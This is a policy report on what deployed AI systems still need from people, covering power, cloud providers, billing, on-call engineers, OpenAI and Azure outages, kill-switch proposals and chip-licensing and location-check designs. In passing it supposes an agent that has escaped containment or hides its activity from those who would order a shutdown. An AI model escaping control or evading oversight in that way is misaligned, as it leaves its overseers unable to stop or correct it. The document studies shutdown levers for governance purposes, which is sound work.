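# Which ongoing human inputs deployed AI systems depend on

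## What a deployed AI system still needs from people

A deployed AI system is a trained model in use, together with the machines, software and people that keep it running. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. Running the model to produce an output is called inference. The host runs the machines used for inference, and is often a cloud company but sometimes the developer or the user.

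An AI model's weights produce answers only while people keep supplying inputs such as electricity and repairs, and keep permitting others, such as an account or a network connection. A chatbot needs some of these inputs every second and can go months without others. Firms that build products on AI need a list of these inputs to know which missing one could take the product down, and officials who worry about a dangerous system need the same list to know which one they could take away. Tracing a single request to a chatbot reveals most of the list.

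### One request, from the screen to the answer

Suppose an office worker types a question into the business version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), a register of the outside companies that handle its customers' data, gives an idea of which companies are involved in the reply. The question goes first to Cloudflare, which receives traffic at data centres close to users around the world and passes it on. Okta, a log-in company, confirms who the user is. The register lists no other company for either job.

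Deployed systems also depend on permissions, which are easiest to see where programs, instead of people, send the requests through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one piece of software calls another. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a reference page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists a separate code for each kind of failure. Code 401 means that something is wrong with the customer's key, the secret string that identifies the account, which may have expired or been revoked. Code 402 means a billing problem, and 403 means that the key is valid but does not cover the request. Code 429 means that the customer has used up a rate limit or a monthly spending cap, and 529 means that the service has more requests than it can handle. Account, payment and capacity are therefore separate inputs, though a user who lacks any of them gets no answer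 and sees little difference between the causes.

Software then assembles the text given to the model. It starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the person or organisation that builds a product on a model and sets its permissions. It adds the earlier part of the conversation, which has to be stored in a separate database because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. If the question concerns recent events or a company's own files, the software may also fetch and add search results or documents. This step, called retrieval, works only as long as the owner of the search index or the files allows it.

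A server holds a copy of the model's weights in the memory of its chips. The chips calculate which fragment of a word is likely to come next, pick one, add it to the text and repeat. Each fragment takes another pass through the weights, so the power, cooling and hardware have to keep working until the answer is finished. Anthropic warns programmers that an answer can break off partway, after the server has reported success. OpenAI lists six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras.

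A chatbot stops after each answer, while an agent carries out tasks over many steps. An agent runs in a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory, credentials and a loop in which to act. The scaffold reads the model's output, runs a command or opens a web page, and sends the result back as the next request. Each round needs the same inputs as the first, and somebody has to pay for all of them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent could produce over five million fragments of output a day, at a cost of about $75.

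### What arrives between requests

Deployed systems need other inputs less often. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) point out in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* that data centres need technicians to maintain them as well as electricity and water to run. The hardware also needs periodic replacement. Programs need upkeep too. On Anthropic's own API, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests written for an earlier version of the tool that lets a model operate a computer, so an operator who moves an agent to the newer model has to rewrite that part of it first.

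People also shape a model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model acts. Much of this relies on human labelling, meaning paid or volunteered judgements, such as ratings and corrections, that developers use to train or check a model. Muldoon and colleagues describe a common method in which people rank a model's answers, the rankings are turned into a reward, and training pushes the model towards answers with higher rewards. Machine-learning engineers do some of this work, but low-paid contractors in poorer countries do much of it. People also review content after a model's release. When OpenAI's models flag a customer's content as breaking the company's rules, OpenAI may share samples with outside reviewers, including staff of the outsourcing firm TaskUs in the Philippines. Some deployed systems also need a person to step in live when the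 machine cannot decide what to do, which is rare for chatbots but important for driverless taxis.

Muldoon and colleagues trace ChatGPT's supply chain back to the mines that yield the metals in its chips and to ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines for printing the most advanced chips. These suppliers determine how many AI systems the world can build and how soon it can replace worn-out hardware. But ChatGPT would still work as usual the day after ASML stopped deliveries, so supplying something essential for building a system doesn't necessarily give anyone control over it once it is running.

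### Halting, degrading and ageing

A deployed AI system that loses a human input can halt, degrade, or age. It halts if it stops producing output, degrades if it keeps running but immediately performs worse, and ages if it works exactly as before while the world changes.

The most obvious result of losing human input is that the system stops working. For example, if the credit card that pays for a shop's website chatbot expires, the chatbot's next request returns a billing error, and it can't answer customers until somebody enters a new card.

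Degradation is harder to notice than outright failure because no error code appears, as Anthropic learned in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. A change on March 26 introduced a bug: once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its messages short. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the same models through the API, without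 this software, were unaffected. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the last fix came on April 20, nearly seven weeks after the first change. Deployed systems therefore depend on the people who write and check the software around the model.

A deployed AI system can become outdated even if nothing in it changes. For example, a tax-advice bot on a private server with no internet connection will explain the old thresholds just as fluently after a new tax year begins. A user who does not know the new figures will have no sign that anything is wrong.

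The effect of losing an input depends on how much is lost and what the system is used for, so it has to be judged for each system and job. A system with no chips stops, while one with too few slows down or turns some users away. Losing retrieval barely affects a bot that corrects grammar but leaves one that reports the news unable to do its job.

### Four questions for each case

When a deployed AI system loses an input it depends on, reserves and workarounds often delay or soften the effect. Anthropic's software for calling its API retries a failed request twice by default, so a brief overload may look to the user like a short delay. Even losing grid electricity, which seems the most immediate need, may not stop a system at once. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events in which data centres lost their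 grid connection and kept running on backup power on the site.

The number of companies that control an input to an AI system can change within a few years. According to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 to 2023. By July 2026, OpenAI listed six. Each provider is now less able to stop ChatGPT alone, but the list does not show whether the other five could replace the computing capacity of one that withdrew. Having six computing providers also does not rule out bottlenecks elsewhere, since the same list names only one company for delivering traffic.

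Sometimes a contract, more than engineering, makes an input hard to replace. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI required all training and inference to run on Microsoft's cloud, whatever its rivals offered. In February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the launch of its GPT-4.5 model because, in chief executive Sam Altman's words, it had "run out of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computing. Months later the two companies rewrote the contract, and Built In reports that OpenAI could then buy computing capacity from any provider.

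Withholding an input can disrupt more than the AI system it is meant to stop. A cloud data centre usually serves many customers, so cutting it off to stop one model would affect all of them. Whoever controls the input may also depend on the revenue or service they would be cutting off.

Together the answers show whether anyone has leverage, meaning the ability to halt or degrade a system by withholding an input, in time and without unacceptable harm. A party can control an essential input and still have no leverage, because the stockpile would outlast the dispute or because withholding the input would do more damage than the system does.

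### Three arrangements

The human inputs a deployed AI system needs depend heavily on where its weights are. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. ChatGPT and Claude Code both work this way. Claude Code's scaffold runs on the programmer's own computer, but it relies on a model hosted by Anthropic for all the reasoning.

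In a second arrangement, a developer's model runs inside a customer's closed environment. The weights are not public, but the customer has a copy on machines it owns or leases, perhaps cut off from the internet. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, fine-tunes it for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent or the hardware. The developer could not shut the agent down itself and would have to enforce the licence.

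Under the last arrangement, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download (open weights), usually under a licence, and users run the model on machines they own or rent (self-hosting). Some models run on an ordinary computer, while others need a rack of servers. Bollinger and colleagues note that when a self-hosted agent runs entirely on its operator's own hardware, there is no billing relationship and no third party can see what the agent is doing.

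| Input | Hosted model | Developer's model in a customer's closed environment | Self-hosted model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities; backup power at the data centre | Utilities; backup power at the customer's site or its landlord's | Each user's utility or rental company |
| Chips, servers and repairs | Developer and its cloud partners | Customer, or the host it has chosen | User, or the company that rents out the machines |
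| Weights | Developer | Customer has a copy under the developer's licence | Everyone who has downloaded them |
| Account and payment | Developer or cloud partner, checked at each request | Contract between developer and customer | None for the model; a bill for any rented machines |
| System prompt and scaffold | Developer and operator | Mostly the customer | User |
| Retrieval | Search supplier, or owner of the documents | Customer's own files; outside search only if the environment allows it | Whatever source the user connects |
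| Fine-tuning and human labelling | Developer | Developer for new versions; customer where the licence permits | User or volunteers; developer only if it publishes again |

The developer appears in fewer of the table's rows as you read from left to right. The source of electricity hardly changes, since every copy needs a utility or a generator, but the number of sites does. One developer's service may run in a few dozen large data centres, while copies of a popular open model can run at thousands of sites, each with its own electricity meter. Colgan and colleagues observe that running even a leading model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

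### Who could throw a switch

Interest in this list of inputs grew during 2026, when American politicians proposed laws that would require an "AI kill switch". In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort possible interventions by level, from the hardware that runs a system up to the software and communications through which it acts. At the infrastructure level, people can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. At the network level, they can block one internet address or cut the links between many. They can also restrict access to a model's API or restrict particular harnesses (another word for scaffolds). Each level offers both narrow and broad actions, and the broad ones do more harm to bystanders.

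Every level also has what Feldgoise and colleagues call an intervention owner: whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. That may not be the developer. Colgan and colleagues set out a sequence of emergency steps that depend on different owners. A developer can shut down its model, but this fails if copies are already running on other people's machines. A data centre's operator can shut the building down, if it can be reached and is willing. To cut a site off from the internet against its owner's wishes, officials would have to reach many private network companies, and missing one connection could defeat the attempt. Cutting power through the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly option, and backup generators may keep the site running.

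No single measure therefore suits every incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial chatbot, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking an address or restricting API access. An agent that has escaped containment without its host's knowledge may require several broad measures at once. They add that before anyone gives an order, somebody has to know where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

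Experts who seem to disagree about how hard it is to shut down an AI system are often making different assumptions about who owns it. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who thinks a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because "You literally unplug a cable." Colgan and colleagues conclude in a white paper that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to a runaway system quickly. Both can be right, because Vermeer has in mind people who can reach the cable, while the white paper is about a government that must compel them. Vermeer also doubts that a company would use the switch, even if it were easy to build, since stopping a system would disrupt the company's operations and weaken its competitive position.

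### Nine cases, and their limits

Much of this remains guesswork for any particular system, because companies keep their suppliers' identities secret and rarely publish what would happen without them. The best evidence comes from cases where an input failed, its holder withdrew it, or people fought over it. The nine cases below range from outages at well-known chatbots to a proposed law on shutdown powers. Each mainly concerns a different input or a different way of controlling one, and together they cover all three arrangements.

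These cases cannot show how often inputs fail, because they were chosen from failures that attracted attention. An input with a good substitute may disappear without anyone outside the company noticing. One system's experience is also not a safe guide to another's, or even to the same system's two years later. OpenAI, for example, moved from one cloud provider to six. The hardest inference is from accidental outages to deliberate shutdowns. In an outage, engineers, suppliers and customers all want the service back, so their success or failure is weak evidence about a shutdown that the host resists. It is even weaker evidence about an AI system that hides what it is doing from the people who would have to order the shutdown.

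## Chatbot outages and the power, servers and engineers behind them

Hosted chatbots fail often enough to show what happens when they lose electricity, servers, network links or the people who maintain them. After a serious failure, the company sometimes publishes a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) found post-mortems in only about 6% of 537 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. OpenAI wrote most of those post-mortems. Four OpenAI post-mortems from 2024 to 2026 each describe a failure with a different cause.

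### Four failures at OpenAI

On the afternoon of December 11, 2024, every OpenAI service failed or slowed badly, although the chips and their power supply were fine. OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. One part of each cluster, the data plane, handles users' requests, and another, the control plane, administers the machines. Services find one another through a directory that depends on the control plane. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to a new monitoring tool. Engineers had tried it on a test cluster without trouble, but in the largest clusters it made thousands of machines send demanding requests to the control plane at once, which overwhelmed it. Each machine held a temporary copy of the directory, so services kept working for a while and the roll-out continued. Over the next 20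 minutes those copies expired, and the services could no longer find one another.

Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., three minutes before customers felt any effect, and by 3:16 engineers knew the cause. They only had to remove the tool, but they had to do it through the control planes, which were too overloaded to access. They shrank some clusters, blocked new administrative requests and gave the control planes more capacity until they regained access. The disruption peaked at 3:40 and the last cluster recovered at 7:38, more than four hours after engineers had found the fault.

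Two weeks later, the power failed at a data centre belonging to one of OpenAI's cloud providers. From 10:40 a.m. on December 26, more than 90% of requests to ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many API services returned errors. The text completions API, which continues a piece of text, kept working. The power failure had taken down databases that ChatGPT needs, so the chatbot was unusable even though OpenAI could still run models. OpenAI had copies of the databases in other regions, but switching a whole region to them took manual work by the cloud provider (OpenAI, 2024). The provider moved some databases, but the size of OpenAI's operation slowed the work. ChatGPT fully recovered at 6:20 p.m., and only because the provider had restored the region by then.

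A brief power failure can disrupt service for much longer, because the machines and the programs on them have to recover. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), its cloud incident log, records a power interruption at one data centre in the West US region on February 7, 2026. Customers had intermittent problems for about 20 hours.

OpenAI's June 2025 outage built up much more slowly. At 11:36 p.m. on June 9, a daily automatic update on the company's rented GPU servers restarted a network program, which clashed with another program and erased the servers' network routes. The GPUs still worked but could not be reached. Engineers spread the load over the remaining servers, and two hours later only about 5% of requests were failing. Errors then rose to a peak of about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the machines, so its engineers had to reinstall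 the system software. At 6:49 a.m. they deployed an automatic process to restart the machines still cut off. Full service returned at 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the update.

The outage of July 23, 2026 began at an infrastructure provider that OpenAI (2026) does not name. The provider's maintenance system applied a routine job to too many network devices and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. Errors started at 7:44 a.m. About an hour later, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions, and by about 11:26 the provider had undone the change. The provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with bogus traffic, then activated in more regions and dropped genuine requests. Engineers at both companies had to lift those defences, and the last services recovered at about 2:26 p.m.

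The provider was almost certainly Microsoft. Petri's news report *Microsoft* describes the same fault and puts the start of an outage in the West US region at 7:44 a.m. on the same day. The work behind the outage began as a repair to an optical device that posed a reliability risk, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (2026) reports that programs running entirely inside the region kept going. As in June 2025, the computers were working but nobody outside could use them.

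Three of these four failures began with work meant to maintain or monitor the system. OpenAI's engineers ended two of the outages, and the other two lasted until a cloud provider acted. The faulty monitoring tool caused its worst disruption within half an hour, but most of the service kept running all night after some GPU servers were lost.

### How much of the time a chatbot works

Engineers measure reliability as availability, the share of time for which a service works:

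availability = working time between failures ÷ (working time between failures + repair time)

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that the three companies had reported on their public status pages up to August 2024. ChatGPT's incidents took 3.64 hours to resolve on average, and a new one began every 4.01 days, or 96.2 hours. Subtracting the repair time leaves 92.6 hours of normal operation. Availability is then 92.6 ÷ (92.6 + 3.64), or about 96.2%, which would mean some 27 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

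Chu and colleagues calculated much better availability from the outage records, at 99.66%, or about two and a half hours of downtime a month. The gap arises because most incidents don't take the whole service down. ChatGPT had 157 incidents in the period but only 70 recorded outages, and just 28 of those affected most users. OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. If it counted those minutes in full, ChatGPT's availability would be about 99.4%. A company's published percentage therefore depends a good deal on what it counts as downtime.

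The formula also shows how much slow repairs reduce availability. If the same failures took ten times as long to fix, availability in the example would drop from 96% to about 72%.

More recent counts, based on a different measure, suggest that disruption has become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of complaints that American users made on Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Across four major AI apps, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use a service and how much they rely on it, so these figures don't show that the services failed eight times as often.

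### Who does the repairs

On-call engineers, who take turns being available day and night, respond to these failures. The most detailed figures on their work come from Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. The three work at Microsoft and had access to internal records of a large service that runs AI models for customers. They studied all 156 incidents between April and June 2025 that were graded 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4. Engineers sorted each incident by cause under written rules, and when they relabelled a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched.

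About 60% of the incidents started in the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and carries out requests, mostly because requests timed out or the engine ran out of memory or other resources. Infrastructure problems, including faulty machines and storage, accounted for only 20%, wrong model settings for 16%, and operational problems such as badly set alarms for 4%. Of all the incidents, 96% affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses to which customers send requests.

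Monitoring software noticed 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. Fixing them was a different matter:

| What ended the incident | Incidents | Share | How it was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical change; the problem cleared by itself | 75 | 48% | Engineers checked and decided to wait |
| Urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% | Engineers |
| More computing capacity | 15 | 10% | Engineers |
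| Restarting machines or moving work off them | 14 | 9% | Partly automated |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 | 4% | Partly automated |
| Deleting a faulty installation | 1 | 1% | Engineers |

The repairs were often slow. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same incidents, reports a median of six to eight hours from the start of a problem to its fix, depending on the month. In May 2025, a quarter of incidents took 49 hours or more. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues argue that many repairs are risky to automate because a wrong step can do a lot of damage, and that traffic grows so quickly that rules written for last month's load may not suit this month's.

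Automation helped with some well-understood faults. After Microsoft's engineers introduced a way to keep long-running connections alive, the share of one customer's requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. Ranganathan and colleagues chose that customer to illustrate the effect, so the average improvement may have been smaller. The data are from spring 2025, and newer AI tools may since have taken over some of the engineers' work.

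*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader Microsoft study, supports the same conclusion. It compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to fix. This was partly because many of the services were new, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Only 19.7% of the serious AI incidents that the study examined in depth ended without human help.

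Some faults also need a person because their symptoms are misleading. According to Chen and colleagues, a faulty GPU can look healthy because it keeps processing requests, even though its output is gibberish. During an outage on June 2, 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex received error 429 although they had not reached any limit. OpenAI (2026) found that the component that checks those limits was having problems, and the system treated everyone as over the limit.

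Automatic repair can undo a human one. Early on July 25, 2026, a faulty settings change broke logins across ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and engineers reversed it within an hour. Ninety minutes later, an automated process installed the same faulty settings again because a bug had stopped the engineers' block from working. Engineers had to reverse the change a second time (OpenAI, 2026).

### How long servers would run unattended

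Nobody has published a test in which a company leaves a large chatbot running without staff, but we can roughly estimate what would happen, starting with the chips. Cloud companies rarely disclose how often their GPUs fail, so this estimate assumes that each has a 9% chance of failing within a year. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs. If they fail independently, the chance that all eight survive the year is 0.91⁸, or about 47%.

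The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. Halving it to 4.5% raises the server's chance of going a year without losing a chip to 69%, and doubling it to 18% lowers the chance to 20%. At the 9% rate, the server has about a 94% chance of losing no chip in a month. A model too big for one server is more likely to be interrupted, because one broken chip can stop the whole model. If it runs on four servers with 32 chips in total, the chance of losing no chip in a year is only about 5%.

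A big service runs many copies of its models, so these failures would reduce its capacity but not shut it down. Out of 1,000 eight-chip servers, about 470 would still have all their chips working after a year. If the software sent requests only to working servers, users might notice only slower answers and more rejected requests at busy times.

This estimate covers only chips. It leaves out spare servers, which would keep the service running longer, and cooling failures, such as a broken pump, which could stop the service within hours if no one responded. It also assumes that chips fail independently, although one electrical fault or bad batch of parts can take out many together. Some chip faults also disappear after a restart.

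Software would probably cause trouble long before the chips wore out. In the 91 days that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 60 incidents ended only when engineers changed code or settings, added capacity or deleted something, about one every day and a half. Human mistakes caused some of those 60, which would not have happened without staff. But roughly 65 of all 156 incidents were time-outs or exhausted resources, which come largely from user demand, and that demand would continue after the engineers had gone. Since almost every incident hit just one endpoint, the platform would lose its services one at a time.

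Some routine maintenance also has deadlines. Programs identify themselves to each other with digital keys that expire, and Chen and colleagues describe an incident in which expired keys stopped one service from logging in to another. Automatic updates keep arriving even when nobody is there to check them, and an automatic update caused OpenAI's outage in June 2025.

A large hosted chatbot with no engineers would therefore probably start losing functions within days, mostly because of software faults, while most of its chips would last for months. A small, quiet system might last much longer. If it has a fixed number of users, no automatic updates and no keys that expire, its first serious problem may well be a hardware failure.

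### Stopping a chatbot by cutting its power or network

An outage also suggests how well a deliberate cut would work. Losing power or a network connection halts the affected machines at once, and the December 26 failure shows that losing one data centre could take down most of ChatGPT. The cloud provider had considerable leverage over OpenAI that day because it ran the building and only its staff could switch the databases over.

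OpenAI has been trying to reduce that dependence ever since. After the power failure, it announced a new software layer between its products and their databases, so that it could switch to copies elsewhere without waiting for a provider. When a region lost its connection in July 2026, engineers sent traffic to other regions, though it took them an hour to start. They now plan to automate more of that decision. In March 2026, a network fault disrupted two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the company ended the errors by moving the work to healthy machines. Such improvements make the service more reliable, but they also make a cut at any one site less effective as a way of stopping the model.

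Extra sites do not protect against a fault they all share. On March 9 and 10, 2026, a platform problem disrupted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model on Microsoft's cloud in seven regions at the same time, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The log-in system is another shared component. On November 21, 2026, up to 75% of requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed in an outage of about three and a half hours. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the failure to a database maintenance job that knocked out both copies the log-in system reads from, including the one kept as a backup.

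The fastest way to halt a hosted model is therefore probably through shared software, such as log-ins, settings and traffic control, which the developer and its cloud partners can access. A power company or government with control over one building can do less, because stopping the whole service from outside would require finding and cutting off every site that could take over the work. In the December 11 outage, the developer's engineers brought down every product with one faulty tool and then found that they had locked themselves out. An emergency stop that disabled the control planes in the same way could leave nobody able to choose which parts stayed off.

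A host that wanted to resist a deliberate shutdown could probably reverse it more easily than accidental outages suggest, because its engineers would not have to search for an unknown fault. They would know exactly what had been cut off and could put all their effort into restoring the service elsewhere.

The other limit on this leverage is the disruption to everyone else. *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 900 million people use OpenAI's platform each week. Cutting off a cloud region also disrupts companies that have nothing to do with AI. After the West US failure, Barua's monitoring firm detected a wave of outages at other online services. Officials might accept such disruption for a few hours in a grave emergency, but they would be unlikely to accept it over one customer's misuse.

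On-call engineers could also withhold their work, but the service would get worse unevenly over days or weeks, giving managers time to replace them with other engineers or automatic tools. Engineers therefore have some bargaining power with their employer, but no quick way to stop a dangerous system.

The practical way for customers to protect themselves from outages is to use a second provider. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different AI companies up to August 2024, so one company's chatbot could stand in for another's. That finding may hold less well today. At the time, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's, but by July 2026 OpenAI was also using Google's. A customer who pays for both chatbots may be less protected than it seems if the two share a data centre or a network.

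### What a self-hosted server still needs

People who run an open model on their own machine avoid most of the failures described above. They don't need an account server, a remote database or a connection to a cloud region, and no provider can install a faulty update. Notebookcheck (2026) therefore considers such a model more dependable than a cloud service, but acknowledges that models small enough for ordinary devices are not as good as the big hosted ones.

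Chatbots that run on an office server or a laptop still need electricity, cooling and someone who can fix the machine. If a server fails, a cloud company can send its work to another, but an office with only one server loses its chatbot until a replacement part arrives. The office has no on-call team, so if the program crashes at night, the chatbot may stay down until somebody comes in and restarts it. Anyone who wants to stop that system from outside has to reach the building or its power supply. A laptop could keep running on its battery for a few hours after the mains power was cut.

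## Nvidia's chips and whether hardware already sold can be switched off

An organisation that runs AI on its own chips doesn't need a cloud company's permission, but it could still depend on the chips' maker if the maker had kept a way to turn them off. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government asked whether Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had kept a way to turn off chips it had already sold.

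### From a Chinese summons to an American bill

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had made weak enough to sell in China under American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator, citing unnamed American experts, claimed Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied on August 5 with a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips had one and argued that they never should, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit it too.

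The regulator's statement also mentioned calls in the US Congress for tracking. In May 2025, Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have some means of detecting smuggling. Foster had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which would have been a true off-switch. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted calls for checks on a chip's location through site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself. These checks would not stop a chip from working.

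Nvidia's position on smuggling changed over the next 18 months. Shortly before the bill appeared, chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

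The industry also disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, so there is only his word for this, but Nvidia's products now support his account. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company began requiring neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia enforces this by requiring cloud companies to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast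 Asia*.

Congress may soon go further. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Three export-control bills had needed only his approval to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The H200, one generation older, can still be sold there case by case. The Chip Security Act was one of three candidates for the defence bill in November, but Congress had not passed the package as of December 4.

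### A licence that runs out

Much of the debate about building control into chips goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. It proposed that AI chips carry security features that would let governments enforce rules after a sale, such as an operating licence that the chip's owner has to keep renewing.

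The most detailed design, by the researcher James Petrie, works like prepaid credit:

1. The manufacturer permanently writes a public key, a number for checking digital signatures, into the chip.
2. When the chip needs more credit, it generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority agrees to renew, it signs a licence containing that number with a private key that only it holds.
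4. The chip checks the signature and adds the credit. The random number is new each time, so an old licence won't work again.
5. Each calculation uses up some credit. When none remains, the circuit causes faults that make the chip useless.

Petrie would put thousands of copies of this circuit throughout the chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic, so that disabling one would not unlock the logic controlled by the others. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

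RAND has described a gentler version, in which the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired. An answer that usually took ten seconds would then take nearly 17 minutes. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have.

The H100 already contains some of the necessary parts. It has secret keys installed at the factory, checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature, and counts the operations it performs. But the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. The security features are meant to keep cloud customers' data separate, and they don't protect the chip from physical attacks by its owner.

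Ansari grades 20 kinds of hardware control as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Off-switches in the chip fall under "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### A signal that has to keep arriving

Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI suggested a stricter arrangement in an interview with Hall. Every data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute, so the authorities could switch off a chip by no longer sending the message. Engineers call this kind of message a keep-alive signal.

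The main choice in either design is how long permission lasts. With a one-minute signal, the authorities could stop a chip almost at once, but a network fault of a few minutes would also stop it and every other chip relying on the same service. A chip with a 30-day licence would keep running through most faults, but an owner who lost permission just after a renewal could keep using the chip for a month. If the licence counted calculations instead of days, as Petrie's does, an owner could make it last twice as long by running the chip half as much.

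A keep-alive system needs the same unbuilt circuits as a licence. It also needs a signalling service that almost never fails, which would be hard to provide, given that faults in a shared log-in system can take down most of ChatGPT. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as "the authorities" for a chip that an American company designed, a Taiwanese factory made and a Malaysian firm owns.

### Finding a chip by its response time

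A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange took, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal must make a round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can make it seem closer only by copying its secret key to another device near the server.

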